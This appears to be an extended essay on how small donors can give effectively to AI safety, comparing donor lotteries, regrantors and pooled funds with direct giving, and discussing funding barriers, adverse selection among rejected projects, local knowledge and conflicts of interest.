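A standing fund hires people for their judgement, and they keep what they learn from one round to the next, whereas a lottery gives the decision to a beginner each year. The critic who doubted the demand for lotteries thought this was reason enough for donors to give to EA Funds instead. For AI safety, that meant the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor who wants the same arrangement now would look first at its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

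Regranting keeps the decisions separate. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records $5.1 million in 331 grants by 22 regrantors. That is about $15,000 per grant and $230,000 per regrantor, so the average regrantor has had roughly the budget that Shulman recommended, without having to win it in a draw. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, spare time and a steady supply of projects. It is raising money for its 2026 programme and accepts small donations. Regrantors explain their grants in public, so donors can check their work before giving. Manifund claims to publish more detail per grant than any other AI safety funder.

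The simplest method is to hand the decision to a trusted person. Karnofsky thought this better than a lottery for any donor who already had someone suitable in mind. In 2016 Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, offered a formal version. He and an anonymous donor met every three weeks to decide on grants from a shared fund, which was mostly the donor's money. They accepted contributions from people who trusted their judgement and lacked the time to choose for themselves. Informally, a donor can ask a friend who works in AI safety where to send $2,000. Donors can also combine these methods: the friend could enter a lottery with the money, or a lottery winner could pass the pot to a regrantor.

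A group can also vote on where its pooled money goes. In the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, donors paid into a shared fund and the forum's users ranked charities to decide which would get it. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) reports 44 donors and 314 voters. The fund of about $15,000 went to two animal welfare groups and a malaria charity, so a donor who cared only about AI safety would have done better to give elsewhere.

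### Can a winner beat a professional?

The critic of lotteries argued that a randomly chosen winner is very unlikely to beat a fund manager after forty hours of research. He thought success would be more plausible after a few months of work, perhaps 500 hours, but that this was too much time to spend on a pot of $100,000 to $200,000.

The break-even formula is more favorable to the winner than he was. At $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000. If the fund's *m* is 1, the winner of a $200,000 pot needs an *m* above 1.125, and the winner of a $100,000 pot needs one above 1.25. These aren't huge improvements. Finding the 500 hours is harder. They amount to about three months of full-time work, but one supporter of the first lottery imagined taking a few weeks off.

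EA Funds gave a different reply in 2020, in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*. A winner who doubts she can beat a fund can give the pot to one. She loses nothing by having the choice, and the pot is large enough to justify investigating which fund is best. This is right if winners judge their own abilities well. A commenter worried that winners would feel pressure to find something original, because giving the money to a fund looks like a waste of a win. EA Funds let people enter anonymously and put winners in touch with experienced grantmakers, which should help a bit.

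Having more money to give also may not lead people to do more research. The donor who worried about explaining a loss to a friend had once earned enough to give away about as much as a lottery winner would. He spent little time on the decision and gave to the same places he would have chosen with far less money. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that every winner will put in 200 hours.

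### Where the money can go

Christiano's donor-advised fund could pay only registered charities. This ruled out political donations and informal help for individuals, and Shulman noted that local knowledge is especially useful for helping individuals. For example, the fund could not give a researcher $3,000 to cover her rent while she finishes a paper, though a friend could.

Later lotteries allowed a wider range of grants. EA Funds would consider grants to individuals and unregistered projects if they offered a clear public benefit and passed its due diligence. It still refused to fund partisan political organisations, and its staff expected to refuse political lobbying too. A charitable lottery is therefore a poor fit for money that a donor wants to spend on politics, though she can still toss a coin with a friend who wants to make the same kind of donation.

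### Entering a lottery with the devil

Many people dislike the idea that someone with opposed values might win their money. Suppose ten people each put in $10,000, and one is drawn at random to direct the whole pool. Each donor has a 90% chance of having someone else direct her $10,000 and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of the others' money. These cancel out on average, so she doesn't expect to move any money towards causes she dislikes.

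One supporter argued that a donor should be willing to enter a lottery even with the devil, as long as the devil keeps his promises. Each puts in $10,000, and a coin toss decides who gets the $20,000. The devil has trillions, so he does the same amount of evil whether he wins or loses. If larger sums do more good per dollar, the donor does more good on average by entering.

The argument is weaker if a harmful entrant has less money, because he might use the extra $10,000 to start something he couldn't otherwise afford. So a donor should worry about another entrant only if that entrant would do real harm with the money and would gain more than she would from having a larger sum. This could happen in AI safety, because donors disagree about which projects are harmful, but they can avoid most of the risk by holding a lottery among people who broadly agree.

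### Pooling can average away unusual judgements

In 2026 a writer who works on AI safety communications and policy called for more "unhobbled donors", meaning people willing to give quickly, take risks and support projects that big institutions avoid. The writer objected to pooling because it combines donors with different ideas about how to make AI go well. When an adviser such as Longview puts their money into one fund, the writer argued, the fund ends up supporting whatever is acceptable to everyone, and the donors lose the differences that might have led them to neglected projects.

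Suppose ten donors each have a different favourite project. Each thinks her own favourite has an *m* of 5 and the other nine have an *m* of 0.5. If they pool their money and average their scores, every project gets 0.95, just below what they could get by deferring. The pool therefore funds none of the projects, although each donor thinks one of them is excellent.

When donors disagree, averaging their views can discard useful knowledge, because a donor who has worked with the people behind her favourite may know something the others don't. But if each donor was merely persuaded by a good pitch, averaging helps them all avoid a mistake.

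The objection applies mainly to funds and votes. A lottery doesn't average anything, because one person decides, and Christiano suggested that picking a decision-maker at random may often work better than a committee. A regrantor also decides alone, and the advocate of unhobbled donors recommends regranting. But a lottery reduces the number of people looking for projects. A hundred people giving $1,000 each might notice a hundred different projects, while a single winner with $100,000 will probably fund only a few. Supporters of lotteries replied that most of those hundred people would do similar shallow research and reach similar conclusions. Donors who give separately can also fund the same things if they listen to the same advisers.

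Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, replied to Shulman that he had come to think a lottery was probably a good idea for many small donors. But he suggested that people well placed to recognise small, clearly excellent opportunities should keep some of their money to fund them directly. He expected most of these people to be working in the field already. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, similarly put 40% of his donations into the first lottery and used his knowledge of computer science to look for opportunities himself.

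Shulman agreed, provided that the opportunities were smaller than the sum held back. For larger ones, he thought several such people should form a small pool that could act quickly. Defenders of EA Funds accepted the point too, and one said that anyone with an unusual idea that probably wouldn't get funding otherwise should support it rather than enter the lottery. People disagreed about how many donors this described. One commenter thought that the great majority of small donors, himself included, gave to fairly well-established charities.

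The break-even formula gives a different answer for donors who already know the person they might fund. Someone who has shared an office with a researcher for a year and learns that she needs $2,000 for computing time does not have to spend twenty hours investigating her. If *h* is close to zero, the size of the gift hardly matters, and any *m* above 1 is enough.

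## The view that small donors can do better by giving directly

Even a donor who knows the researcher well should ask why nobody else has paid for the computing time. A large funder wants to make any grant that does more good per dollar than the last dollar it spends, and Coefficient Giving has money it hasn't spent. If a grant that would do three times as much good per dollar is still unfunded, something has kept Coefficient from making it.

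Shulman drew a general rule from this in 2016. He thought it was a strong claim to say that a given charity was a better use of money than Open Philanthropy's reserves, and he wanted an explanation of why large funders had not already funded it. On his view, anyone who says that a small gift has an *m* above 1 has to identify what kept large funders from taking the same opportunity.

### What a barrier does

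A barrier that stops a large funder from giving to a project affects both unknowns in the formula *m* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*. If the funder can give to a good project, it will usually add money until the next dollar there does no more good than its last dollar elsewhere, so *r* falls to about 1. If it can't give, *r* may stay at 3 or 10, and the funder has no grant to withdraw when a small donor gives, so *f* is 0 and *m* equals *r*.

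But a barrier doesn't make a project good. US law stops foundations from giving to hopeless election candidates as well as to promising ones.

In 2015 Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was not yet funding organisations within the effective altruism movement. The grants would have taken a lot of staff time outside its chosen areas. Recipients might have become dependent on Open Philanthropy, and it would have struggled to explain publicly where it agreed and disagreed with the movement. Other donors already knew the organisations well. Karnofsky didn't think the opportunities were outstanding enough to outweigh these concerns. Few of them applied to individual donors, so an individual who agreed with Karnofsky about every organisation could still have been right to give.

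Karnofsky thought the costs might fall, and by the end of 2016 Open Philanthropy was making grants in the area. Beckstead, who had been funding such groups with a private donor since 2012, then had more trouble finding anything as promising and neglected as before. So a barrier that existed two years ago may no longer exist.

A professional's recommendation doesn't show that there is a barrier either. Coefficient Giving publishes suggestions for individual donors from staff members, who do not necessarily speak for the organisation. Berger suggests GiveWell, although Coefficient expects GiveWell's marginal opportunity to be about as cost-effective as its own other marginal opportunities in global health. So he is recommending a gift with an *m* of about 1.

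### Levin's four barriers

In December 2024 Trevor Levin, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, argued in a personal capacity that even small donors could do more than free up a large funder's money. He mentioned that several senior colleagues had argued with him about this, but didn't say whether they doubted that the barriers existed or that small donors could get around them.

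| What keeps a large funder out | Levin's examples | What a small donor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Its money, or too much of it, would make the work less effective | Groups that need a variety of funders | No ties that would compromise the group |
| It can't find, judge or pay for the work in time | Events, individual projects, career changes | Early news of the project and the ability to judge it |
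| The law limits the size of gifts | Election campaigns and the committees that raise money for them | The legal right to give |
| It has decided not to fund the area | Some policy advocacy, research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern | A reason to think the decision was wrong, or was right only for the large funder |

A foundation can think highly of a watchdog group and still withhold funding so that the group stays independent. When a foundation leaves an area altogether, its staff may think the work there is worse, or they may want to avoid damage to the foundation's reputation that an individual wouldn't face. In the second case, the work could be very good value for another donor.

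In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2025), Todd drew on his experience as a recommender in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round to estimate that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. If he was right, a donor who funded a typical group just below that higher bar had an *m* of roughly 1.5 to 3. Coefficient Giving gave similar reasons for its estimate of 2 to 5, including the areas and organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has nearly doubled its giving since 2025, so the gap Todd saw may have narrowed.

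Levin didn't always apply Shulman's test. He recommended Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, to donors who wanted a quick and fairly safe option. He thought its work had improved the public debate, and he noted that small donations would pay for more short reports. These are reasons to expect a gift to do good, but Levin didn't say why a large funder wouldn't pay for the reports.

Donors also don't always have to give directly to get past a barrier. Levin suggested several pooled funds as alternatives, and the staff of the Long-Term Future Fund said it could fill many of the same gaps. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, they wrote that the field needed a funder to move quickly, assess researchers outside major institutions and support "weirder" projects. That fund has closed, but its successor could make the same argument. A donor who has found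 a project that Coefficient won't fund still has to explain why a pooled fund won't fund it.

Levin answered that an individual can give to political campaigns, which many funds can't, and can act faster than any committee. An individual can also support some recipients who care so much about their reputation that a gift from a particular fund would embarrass them. And a donor who does her own research reduces the work of the few people who evaluate grants. He listed tax relief, the time saved, and the chance to give on a regular schedule instead of waiting for something unusually good to turn up as advantages of the funds.

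### Seeding what large funders will scale

The advocate of unhobbled donors made a more ambitious argument in 2026, that large funders are fairly good at giving a proven organisation its second and third large grants but worse at helping new organisations start. When the money from AI companies arrives, its owners will at first have to choose among existing organisations, and small donors who act before then can decide what those organisations are. Small donors also disagree with each other more than the staff of one foundation do, so together they will try a wider range of ideas.

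Todd had compared this to investing in companies. An angel investor puts her own money into a company that may be little more than two people and a plan, and a venture capital firm invests much more once there is something to assess. Todd suggested that "angel donors" could find promising new groups that need less than $250,000 and pass them on to Open Philanthropy.

The comparison with angel investors leaves out their financial reward. An investor who picks well gets rich and can invest more, while one who picks badly runs out of money. A donor who picks badly for ten years can go on giving as long as she has a salary. The advocate of unhobbled donors suggested that large funders could pay rebates to the early backers of projects they later scale, which would help donors with good judgement give more.

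Todd also meant his advice mainly for medium donors. He encouraged people giving between $100,000 and $2 million a year to specialise in one area and spend a day or two a month on research. Even one day a month, valued at $50 an hour, comes to about $5,000 a year, more than the whole gift of someone giving $3,000.

Early donors can take too much credit for the money an organisation later raises. Suppose Alice gives a friend $20,000 to start an organisation, and a large funder later gives it $2 million. She might feel that she has moved a hundred dollars for every dollar she gave. But her friend might have started the organisation anyway, perhaps with savings or another donor's money. Most new organisations never attract $2 million, and the large funder would have spent that money on something else.

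Let *q* be the amount by which Alice's gift raises the chance that the organisation exists and receives the later money. Let *L* be the later money, *R* the good it does per dollar compared with the large funder's last dollar, and *s* the size of Alice's gift. The later funding then adds

*q* × *L* × (*R* − 1) / *s*

to her *m*, on top of whatever her friend achieves with the first $20,000. If *R* is 1.5 and her gift raises the chance by 2 percentage points, this comes to 1, so she matches the last dollar before counting the early work. If it raises the chance by 10 points, it comes to 5. But if the organisation only just clears the large funder's bar, *R* is 1 and Alice gets nothing for the later money, even if it would never have existed without her.

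So a seed gift can do several times as much good as a large funder's last dollar, but only if it starts a project that wouldn't otherwise have started and that turns out to be much better than the funder's marginal grants. The second condition is plausible, since Berger says that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its bar. But if Alice's friend would have found the money six months later, her gift only starts the project six months sooner. The project also takes her friend's time away from other work, which matters more if he left a good job in AI safety.

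An earlier essay on individual donors in AI safety suggested treating such a grant as a hiring decision, in which the donor asks who will enter the field because of it. The essay also suggested that early grants had done much of their good this way. Treating the grant as a hiring decision makes *q* a bit easier to estimate. Alice may have no idea whether her friend's organisation will succeed, but she may know whether he would otherwise take a job at a bank.

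Large funders also do some of this work. Coefficient Giving says it is seeding a larger field now so that organisations will be ready for new money, which is close to the argument for unhobbled donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a Coefficient grantmaker, describes a shift towards working out what the field lacks and recruiting people to build it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed an open application round to make room for it. Small donors may therefore face more competition in starting organisations that Coefficient has thought of, and less in backing people with their own ideas.

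The advocate of unhobbled donors claimed that they can have orders of magnitude more impact than large grantmakers, but was less confident about magnitudes and about what existing funders are doing. The credit formula gives numbers that high only if *q* or *R* is much larger than a donor could normally expect.

### Where the sceptics agree

The critic who replied to Todd in 2021 also advised small donors to fund odd projects and individuals whose promise they can see but an institution can't. The critic's rough test of oddness was whether the donor's parents, friends or employer would find the grant embarrassing. Someone could also save enough to retire early and then do work that no institution would pay for. On a smaller scale, Todd's list included donors spending money on their own productivity, for example by moving closer to work, provided they would pay for the same thing for a friend.

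They disagreed about grants that might bring bad publicity. The critic thought these were an important opening for small donors, and Todd did not.

The dispute, though, is mostly about how common good opportunities are and who can recognise them. The critic assumed that large funders had already paid for the best work unless there was a specific reason to think otherwise. Todd thought it very possible for small donors to do better than large funders, but warned that those funders had already considered and rejected many of the organisations that claim to need money.

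Suppose a donor funds projects that seem to face a barrier. Some do, with an *m* of 3. The rest are weak projects that grantmakers turned down for good reason, with an *m* of 0.3. She beats the last dollar on average if more than a quarter of her projects do face a barrier. If those projects have an *m* of only 1.5, the share has to be nearly 60%. A critic and an advocate could agree on the value of *m* for each kind of project and still give her opposite advice, because they disagree about how well she can tell the two kinds apart.

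Todd said he would probably enter the donor lottery and, if he won, look for someone else to choose the recipients, because he didn't think choosing them was his strength. He might make an exception for an individual or new nonprofit he happened to know about. Levin was saving his money because he thought he would probably find a really valuable use for a five-figure gift within a few years, given how much good work he came across that large funders couldn't support, or couldn't support in time. But he was a professional grantmaker in the field, and someone outside it would hear about far fewer such projects.

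### Donors have different advantages

Some advantages depend more on a donor's circumstances than on her judgement. Another writer, also writing in a personal capacity, described a retired couple who planned to give away at least half of their assets, mainly through GiveWell. They are US citizens, so each can give the legal maximum to several congressional candidates. They have cash now, while many Anthropic employees have to wait until 2027 for theirs. They don't work for an AI company, so a group that tests AI companies' models can take their money without a conflict of interest.

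Small donors also lose less tax relief by funding lobbying, because they pay a lower rate of tax. US 501(c)(4) nonprofits may lobby freely, but their donors can't deduct the gifts. For someone who saves 35% in tax, a deductible gift of $1,000 costs $650, so a dollar given to a lobbying group has to do 1.54 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity to be worth choosing. For someone who saves 12%, the figure is 1.14. Since 2026, people who itemise their deductions also get no federal relief on the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. An itemiser who earns $200,000 and gives $1,000 a year therefore pays no more to support a lobbying group than a charity.

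The writer thought that donors like this couple could find openings at least ten times as cost-effective as those that institutions or AI company staff could fund a year later, but gave no calculation. Asking the couple to change causes is also a problem, because comparative advantage normally benefits both sides through trade, and the law forbids donors to trade political gifts. The couple, who are not excited about AI safety, would have to give to it and hope that strangers gave more to global health in return.

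For a donor who already cares about AI safety, these advantages are fairly easy to use. Anyone with savings can give this year instead of in 2028, and most people don't work for an AI company. Nationality can also help. Many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American funder, and Todd knew of opportunities in China that were open only to Chinese citizens. A donor with one of these advantages can even rely on an adviser to choose the campaign or think tank, then send the money herself.

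Contacts are much harder to acquire, since a donor who never shared an office with a promising researcher can't change that. Levin therefore thought that people who work on AI risk should give within their own field, where they hear about projects before funders do and can judge them better than most donors can. Many of them give to global health or animal welfare instead, to hedge against being wrong about AI or to show that their altruism is sincere. Levin suggested that they work out how much giving to those causes would satisfy these aims, and give the rest of their donations to AI safety.

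### What the choice depends on

The case for giving directly is strongest if small donors often meet good people whom grantmakers don't know, and can tell them apart from people whom grantmakers turned down for good reason. If only insiders can do this, most other donors would do better to pool their money or defer to grantmakers. The case also depends on how much a project loses by waiting a few months for an institution's decision, and whether pooled funds already make grants quickly enough.

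People disagree about whether a large funder that avoids controversial work is protecting itself or has correctly judged the work to be harmful. They also disagree about how much good an extra $1,000 does for a campaign that can't accept large gifts, or for a watchdog that already has several funders. Past grants could show whether small donors started projects that would not otherwise have happened, or only funded them sooner than someone else would have. Deferring to a large funder looks better the sooner that funder spends the money a small gift frees.

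## Whether small donors know things that large funders do not

About 70 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, and each of them can keep up with only so many researchers. They have to judge everyone else from applications, published work and references. Someone who has shared an office with an applicant for two years also knows whether he finishes what he starts, whether he admits mistakes, and whether his best paper was his own idea.

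Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that donors do best where they have this kind of local knowledge. Mowshowitz is a blogger who had by then helped allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money three times. He is most enthusiastic about projects that the donor knows personally and whose merit is hard to show to anyone who doesn't. Large funders are likely to miss such projects, so a gift probably pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. It also shows other funders that somebody who knows the recipient was willing to pay. He calls the gift "a great trade" if others haven't funded the work only because they don't know about it.

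Some good people never ask for funding, so a foundation that only judges applications will miss them. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a regrantor takes credit for prompting three people to ask for funding at all. Applying also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz thinks that people who must keep justifying their work drift towards work that is easy to justify. Anonymous donors support his blog with essentially no conditions, and a donor who already trusts someone can support them in the same way, without an application.

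Economists have studied a similar problem in markets and firms. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that it is scattered among many people and a central planner can't gather it all. In 2002 Jeremy Stein explained why a large firm can fail to use even what its own staff know. He called information soft if only the person who collected it can verify it. A loan officer may be sure that a shopkeeper is honest but be unable to prove it to head office, so head office lends on the basis of the accounts. An officer who expects this has little reason to get to know shopkeepers. In Stein's model, small firms whose managers control the money do better when information is soft, and hierarchies can do better when it is easy to document and pass on.

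A donor who gives $3,000 of her own money to a former colleague doesn't need anyone else's approval. A foundation can partly copy this by giving its staff more discretion, and regranting goes further. But Hayek's argument also relies on prices, which let people in a market learn roughly what everyone else knows. Charity has no such prices, so the donor can't easily tell whether other funders have already looked at her colleague's project and found a problem.

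### Hours per dollar

If Coefficient grants $1 billion this year and its 70 people each work 2,000 hours, it will grant about $7,000 per hour of staff time. Shulman's figure for 2016 was well over $1,000 per hour. A small donor who spends ten hours choosing where to give $5,000 gives $500 per hour, so each of her dollars gets about fourteen times as much attention as each of Coefficient's. The gap is probably wider, because many of the 70 do work other than investigating grants.

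At Coefficient's average rate, a grant of $3.3 million, its average so far this year, gets about 460 hours of investigation. Nobody with $5,000 to give will spend that long on a project, so Coefficient can learn far more about a large project than any small donor can. The small donor's extra time per dollar only helps with small projects, since a $5,000 project would get 42 minutes at Coefficient's rate.

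Smaller institutions don't necessarily spend much more time on each dollar they give. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has roughly one employee and also gives away several thousand dollars an hour.

A reader of *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a donor adviser's guide for new grantmakers, claimed in a comment that $5,000 or $10,000 to help someone write a paper or test an idea could do as much good as a marginal $200,000 spent elsewhere. That would make each dollar 20 to 40 times as valuable, but the reader gave no data. The adviser agreed that small opportunities can be great, but admitted to not being good at finding them.

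An hour of a beginner's time is also worth less than an hour of a professional's. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, says that its lessons came mostly from senior grantmakers and other advisers. A small donor usually has no such colleagues. The donation adviser reports that almost all of their friends who know a lot about giving regret the donations they made until recently, though they presumably thought at the time that they knew what they were doing.

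### Why nobody else has paid

Suppose that 100 projects apply to a large funder and 20 of them are good. The funder's staff are competent but make mistakes, so they fund 16 of the good projects and 8 of the poor ones. That leaves 76 projects looking for money, of which only 4, or about 5%, are good. This effect is called adverse selection.

A small donor knows the person running one of the 76 leftover projects. She has private evidence in his favour, of a kind that would turn up for half of the good projects but only one in twenty of the poor ones. Among the 76, that averages 2 good projects and 3.6 poor ones, so the chance that his project is good is 2 in 5.6, or about 36%.

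If the funder had never seen any of the 100 projects, the same evidence would turn up for 10 good ones and 4 poor ones, so a project with that evidence would have about a 71% chance of being good.

The donor often won't know whether the funder has seen the project. The middle row of the table assumes that half of all projects apply to the funder. The last two columns give the average value of her gift if poor projects have an *m* of 0.3 and good ones 3 or 1.5.

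| Large funder | Chance it is good, before her evidence | After her evidence | Average *m* if good projects are worth 3 | Average *m* if good projects are worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned it down | 5% | 36% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| May or may not have seen it | 14% | 61% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Never saw it | 20% | 71% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the last column, she should fund a project the funder never saw but not one it turned down, even though her opinion of the person is the same in both cases.

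The odds that a project is good are 4.5 times higher if the funder never saw it than if the funder turned it down. The donor's private evidence multiplies the odds by ten, but few donors have evidence that strong. If hers multiplied them by only 4.5, whether the funder turned the project down or never saw it would matter as much as her evidence.

Her evidence also has to be something the funder hasn't already considered. If she admires the applicant because of his published papers, the funder's staff have probably read them too. If she was one of his references, they may already have heard her opinion and turned him down anyway.

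A refusal is weaker evidence against a project when the funder is short of money. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are good, and the funder can afford only 8 and picks 8 good ones. Then 12 of the 92 it rejects are good, and the donor's evidence would raise the chance that her friend's project is one of them from 13% to 60%. The open round that Makiievskyi paid for turned down 548 of its 581 applicants, and many of those it rejected may well have been good. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* described, with details changed, applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. It told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

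Several refusals are stronger evidence against a project than one. If two funders as accurate as the one in the first example had independently turned the project down, her evidence would raise the chance that it was good to only about 11%. But funders read the same papers and talk to each other, so a second refusal is usually weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

One objection from Manifund's side is that funders may worry too much about paying for projects that fail. On this view, funding AI safety is like investing in very young companies, where 99 failures hardly matter if the hundredth company becomes Facebook. A donor who picked at random from the 76 leftovers would do as well as the large funder's last dollar if the 4 good ones had an *m* of about 14. The argument works only if failures waste money without doing harm and if grantmakers overlook extraordinarily good projects.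 Manifund's advocate thought such oversights quite likely, since the best projects don't necessarily look good at the start.

### What grantmakers hear in private

A volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund published anonymised examples of rejected applications, many of which later got money from someone else. One academic presented their research as a new direction, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field said it was a common one. Another applicant had already received a research grant, produced no results and never explained why. A different funder told the volunteer of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. The volunteer also felt unable to recommend some applicants because of worrying conduct, such as plagiarism, faking data or harming colleagues.

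An outsider reading these applications might have seen only promising proposals. The volunteer chose the examples partly because they were interesting, and wrote that most rejected projects didn't seem to justify their cost. Grantmakers' suspicions can also be wrong. The volunteer was still looking into mildly worrying signs about one applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without doing the same checks. The worries seem to have been unfounded.

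Some donors said they funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would also fund it, but more slowly. In several of these cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

Grantmakers have good reasons not to publish this sort of information. Some of it is confidential, and writing it up takes time. Publicly criticising unsuccessful applicants can be cruel and would discourage others from applying. So funders share it privately, if at all. The fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had exchanged information fairly regularly for about a year, and the volunteer was helping to set up a similar exchange for a wider group of funders. The volunteer didn't expect the information to reach individual rich donors systematically, let alone people giving $3,000. Even institutions don't always ask other funders what they know. Manifund did so for only 2 of its first 20 or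 so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

Public guides can hide bad news as well. Mowshowitz leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of extra money and those he thinks his full opinion wouldn't help. He also leaves out groups he doesn't know well enough or that asked not to appear, so a reader can't tell why an organisation is missing.

Small donors often can't find out about budgets either. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the fund's founder, Oliver Habryka, warning that it is "often very hard to tell how much room for funding an organization has". One donor reviews AI policy groups every year before he gives. He emailed Palisade Research, one of his favourites, to ask about its finances and got no reply. He didn't feel qualified to evaluate such groups, but he hadn't found anyone he trusted to do it for him.

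### Who can get professional help

Donors can get some of this information from advisers, but usually only if they give $100,000 or more. Lightcone Commons lets anyone giving away that much this year join as a funder and choose whose evaluations to follow, as long as the organisers trust them to keep confidences. Longview Philanthropy offers potential donors of over $100,000 a report on the first nine months of its *Frontier AI Fund*, during which the fund gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Longview doesn't publish its private funds' reports, so that those funds can support riskier or more confidential projects. It has also offered these larger donors access to its grantmakers and help checking a recipient's claims, finances, conduct and legal standing before giving.

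In 2025, Longview Philanthropy began offering personal advice to people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* now sets the threshold at $1 million.

Coefficient Giving's threshold of $250,000 a year dates from November 2025. Its *Partner With Us* states no minimum, but says the free services are for people who give "at scale". Its *Custom grant portfolios* says these partners will receive regular recommendations from the hundreds of opportunities that staff assess each year.

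Small donors lost another option this autumn when Longview Philanthropy closed its Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview's grantmakers ran the fund, which was open to anyone and had received donations from more than 2,000 people. Longview closed it because running a public fund took a lot of time and Longview considers itself better suited to advising major donors. It pointed the fund's donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview has not evaluated in depth.

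Evaluators can see some private information on small donors' behalf. When Giving What We Can (2023) assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview showed Giving What We Can's evaluators the reasoning behind a selection of grants. A donor who relied on their verdict benefited from that access without giving $100,000.

People who give between $20,000 and $100,000 a year make gifts large enough to deserve research but too small to pay for much of it. When one such donor asked online for an advisory service, a former grantmaker at EA Funds offered a list of AI governance groups to anyone who sent a message. Someone else suggested that three to ten donors could jointly hire a researcher for a month to answer their shared questions. If a month's work cost $8,000, eight donors giving $50,000 each would pay $1,000 apiece, or 2% of their gifts.

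### Giving to people you know

Local knowledge is least reliable when it comes from friendship. Suppose a donor would be enthusiastic about 90% of her friends' good projects and 45% of their poor ones. Her enthusiasm would then only double the odds that a project is good. In the earlier example, that would raise the chance from 5% to 10% for a rejected project and from 20% to 33% for an unseen one. She may feel just as sure as the donor whose evidence multiplied the odds by ten.

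The people who know a project best often have a stake in it. Mowshowitz lists his own policy organisation and blog first. His top choice apart from his own projects is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley. He discloses that he sits on the board of an organisation with ties to Lightcone, that his writing appears on LessWrong, and that he has known everyone involved for a long time. He may be right about Lightcone, and these connections are part of the reason he knows so much about it, but they are also a reason to seek a second opinion.

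A foundation can ask a grantmaker with a conflict of interest to step aside while a colleague decides. A small donor considering a friend's project has to find a reviewer herself, perhaps someone who has never met the friend. If she recommends the project to others, she should tell them about the friendship, because they may otherwise mistake her gift for an independent judgement.

Professional funders also favour people they know. After his first round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that reputations and relationships within effective altruism had strongly influenced the decisions. Someone with experience in airborne disease complained that funders in the movement turned to like-minded people instead of the leading experts. A small donor who knows the same people will probably repeat these mistakes. Her knowledge adds more if she has friends whom AI safety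 grantmakers rarely meet, such as chip engineers or civil servants outside the United States and Britain.

### Becoming known as a donor

People speak differently to someone who might give them money. Within a month or two of taking the job, a grantmaker in animal advocacy noticed that a number of people suddenly wanted to catch up or ask his opinion. They listened more attentively and laughed more at his jokes. Organisations rarely told him bad news about themselves, so he usually heard it from someone else. He began to suspect that old acquaintances who wanted to socialise had other motives, even when they may not have had any.

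A small donor's local knowledge depends partly on her colleagues not seeing her as a source of money. They complain to her about a badly run project because she has no say in its funding. Once she has funded two of them, the others have a reason to be more careful about what they tell her. This is unlikely to happen to someone who gives $500 a year to large charities, but a few gifts of $5,000 could change how people behave in a small research group. She may also find it hard to turn down a friend, or to stop funding one whose work has disappointed her.

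Jaan Tallinn had this problem on a much larger scale. According to Mowshowitz, he created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could honestly tell people that he didn't control the decisions. A small donor can give anonymously, or ask a regrantor to consider her friend alongside other applicants. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends accepting slightly worse results in exchange for being harder to exploit. For example, a donor who always rescues projects at the last minute teaches people to wait until then to ask her.

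The donor who asked for an advice service accepted that personal knowledge matters a great deal when a project is just starting. But he leaned towards thinking that turning so many friendships and working relationships into possible funding relationships was harmful on balance. If he is right, a gift can achieve good results and still make a community slightly less truthful.

### Cheap checks

The easiest check is to ask the applicant who else has considered the project and what they said. An honest applicant can tell the donor in two minutes whether she is in the top row of the table or the bottom one. She can also ask for the budget and any application he has already written. If he has received grants before, she can look for their results. The Long-Term Future Fund volunteer thought that mediocre results from an earlier grant might be the most common reason for rejection among the examples.

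She can ask a specialist with no stake in the project whether the work is new and whether the applicant is good at it. This is how the volunteer learned that the academic's new direction was a common one. If the applicant is an organisation, she can look up its charity registration and public accounts. She can also compare notes with people she trusts, which Mowshowitz recommends so that they don't all repeat the same research.

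If another funder has turned the project down, she can ask that funder about it. The volunteer noted that funders often don't think to do this. The funder can answer more easily if the applicant has given written permission and the question is short, such as "Is there anything that should stop me from giving him $5,000?" A grantmaker who can't discuss the details may still be able to say yes or no. But funders sometimes have to stay silent regardless of what they know, so she shouldn't take silence as reassurance.

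Suppose a small donor doesn't know whether the large funder has seen a project, and good projects have an *m* of 1.5. Finding out is worth about $150 on a $2,000 gift and nearly $800 on a $10,000 gift, measured in the large funder's last dollars, because she can defer to the funder if it turned the project down. Since a grantmaker's time is valuable, she should ask the applicant first and email the funder only for larger gifts or when something seems wrong.

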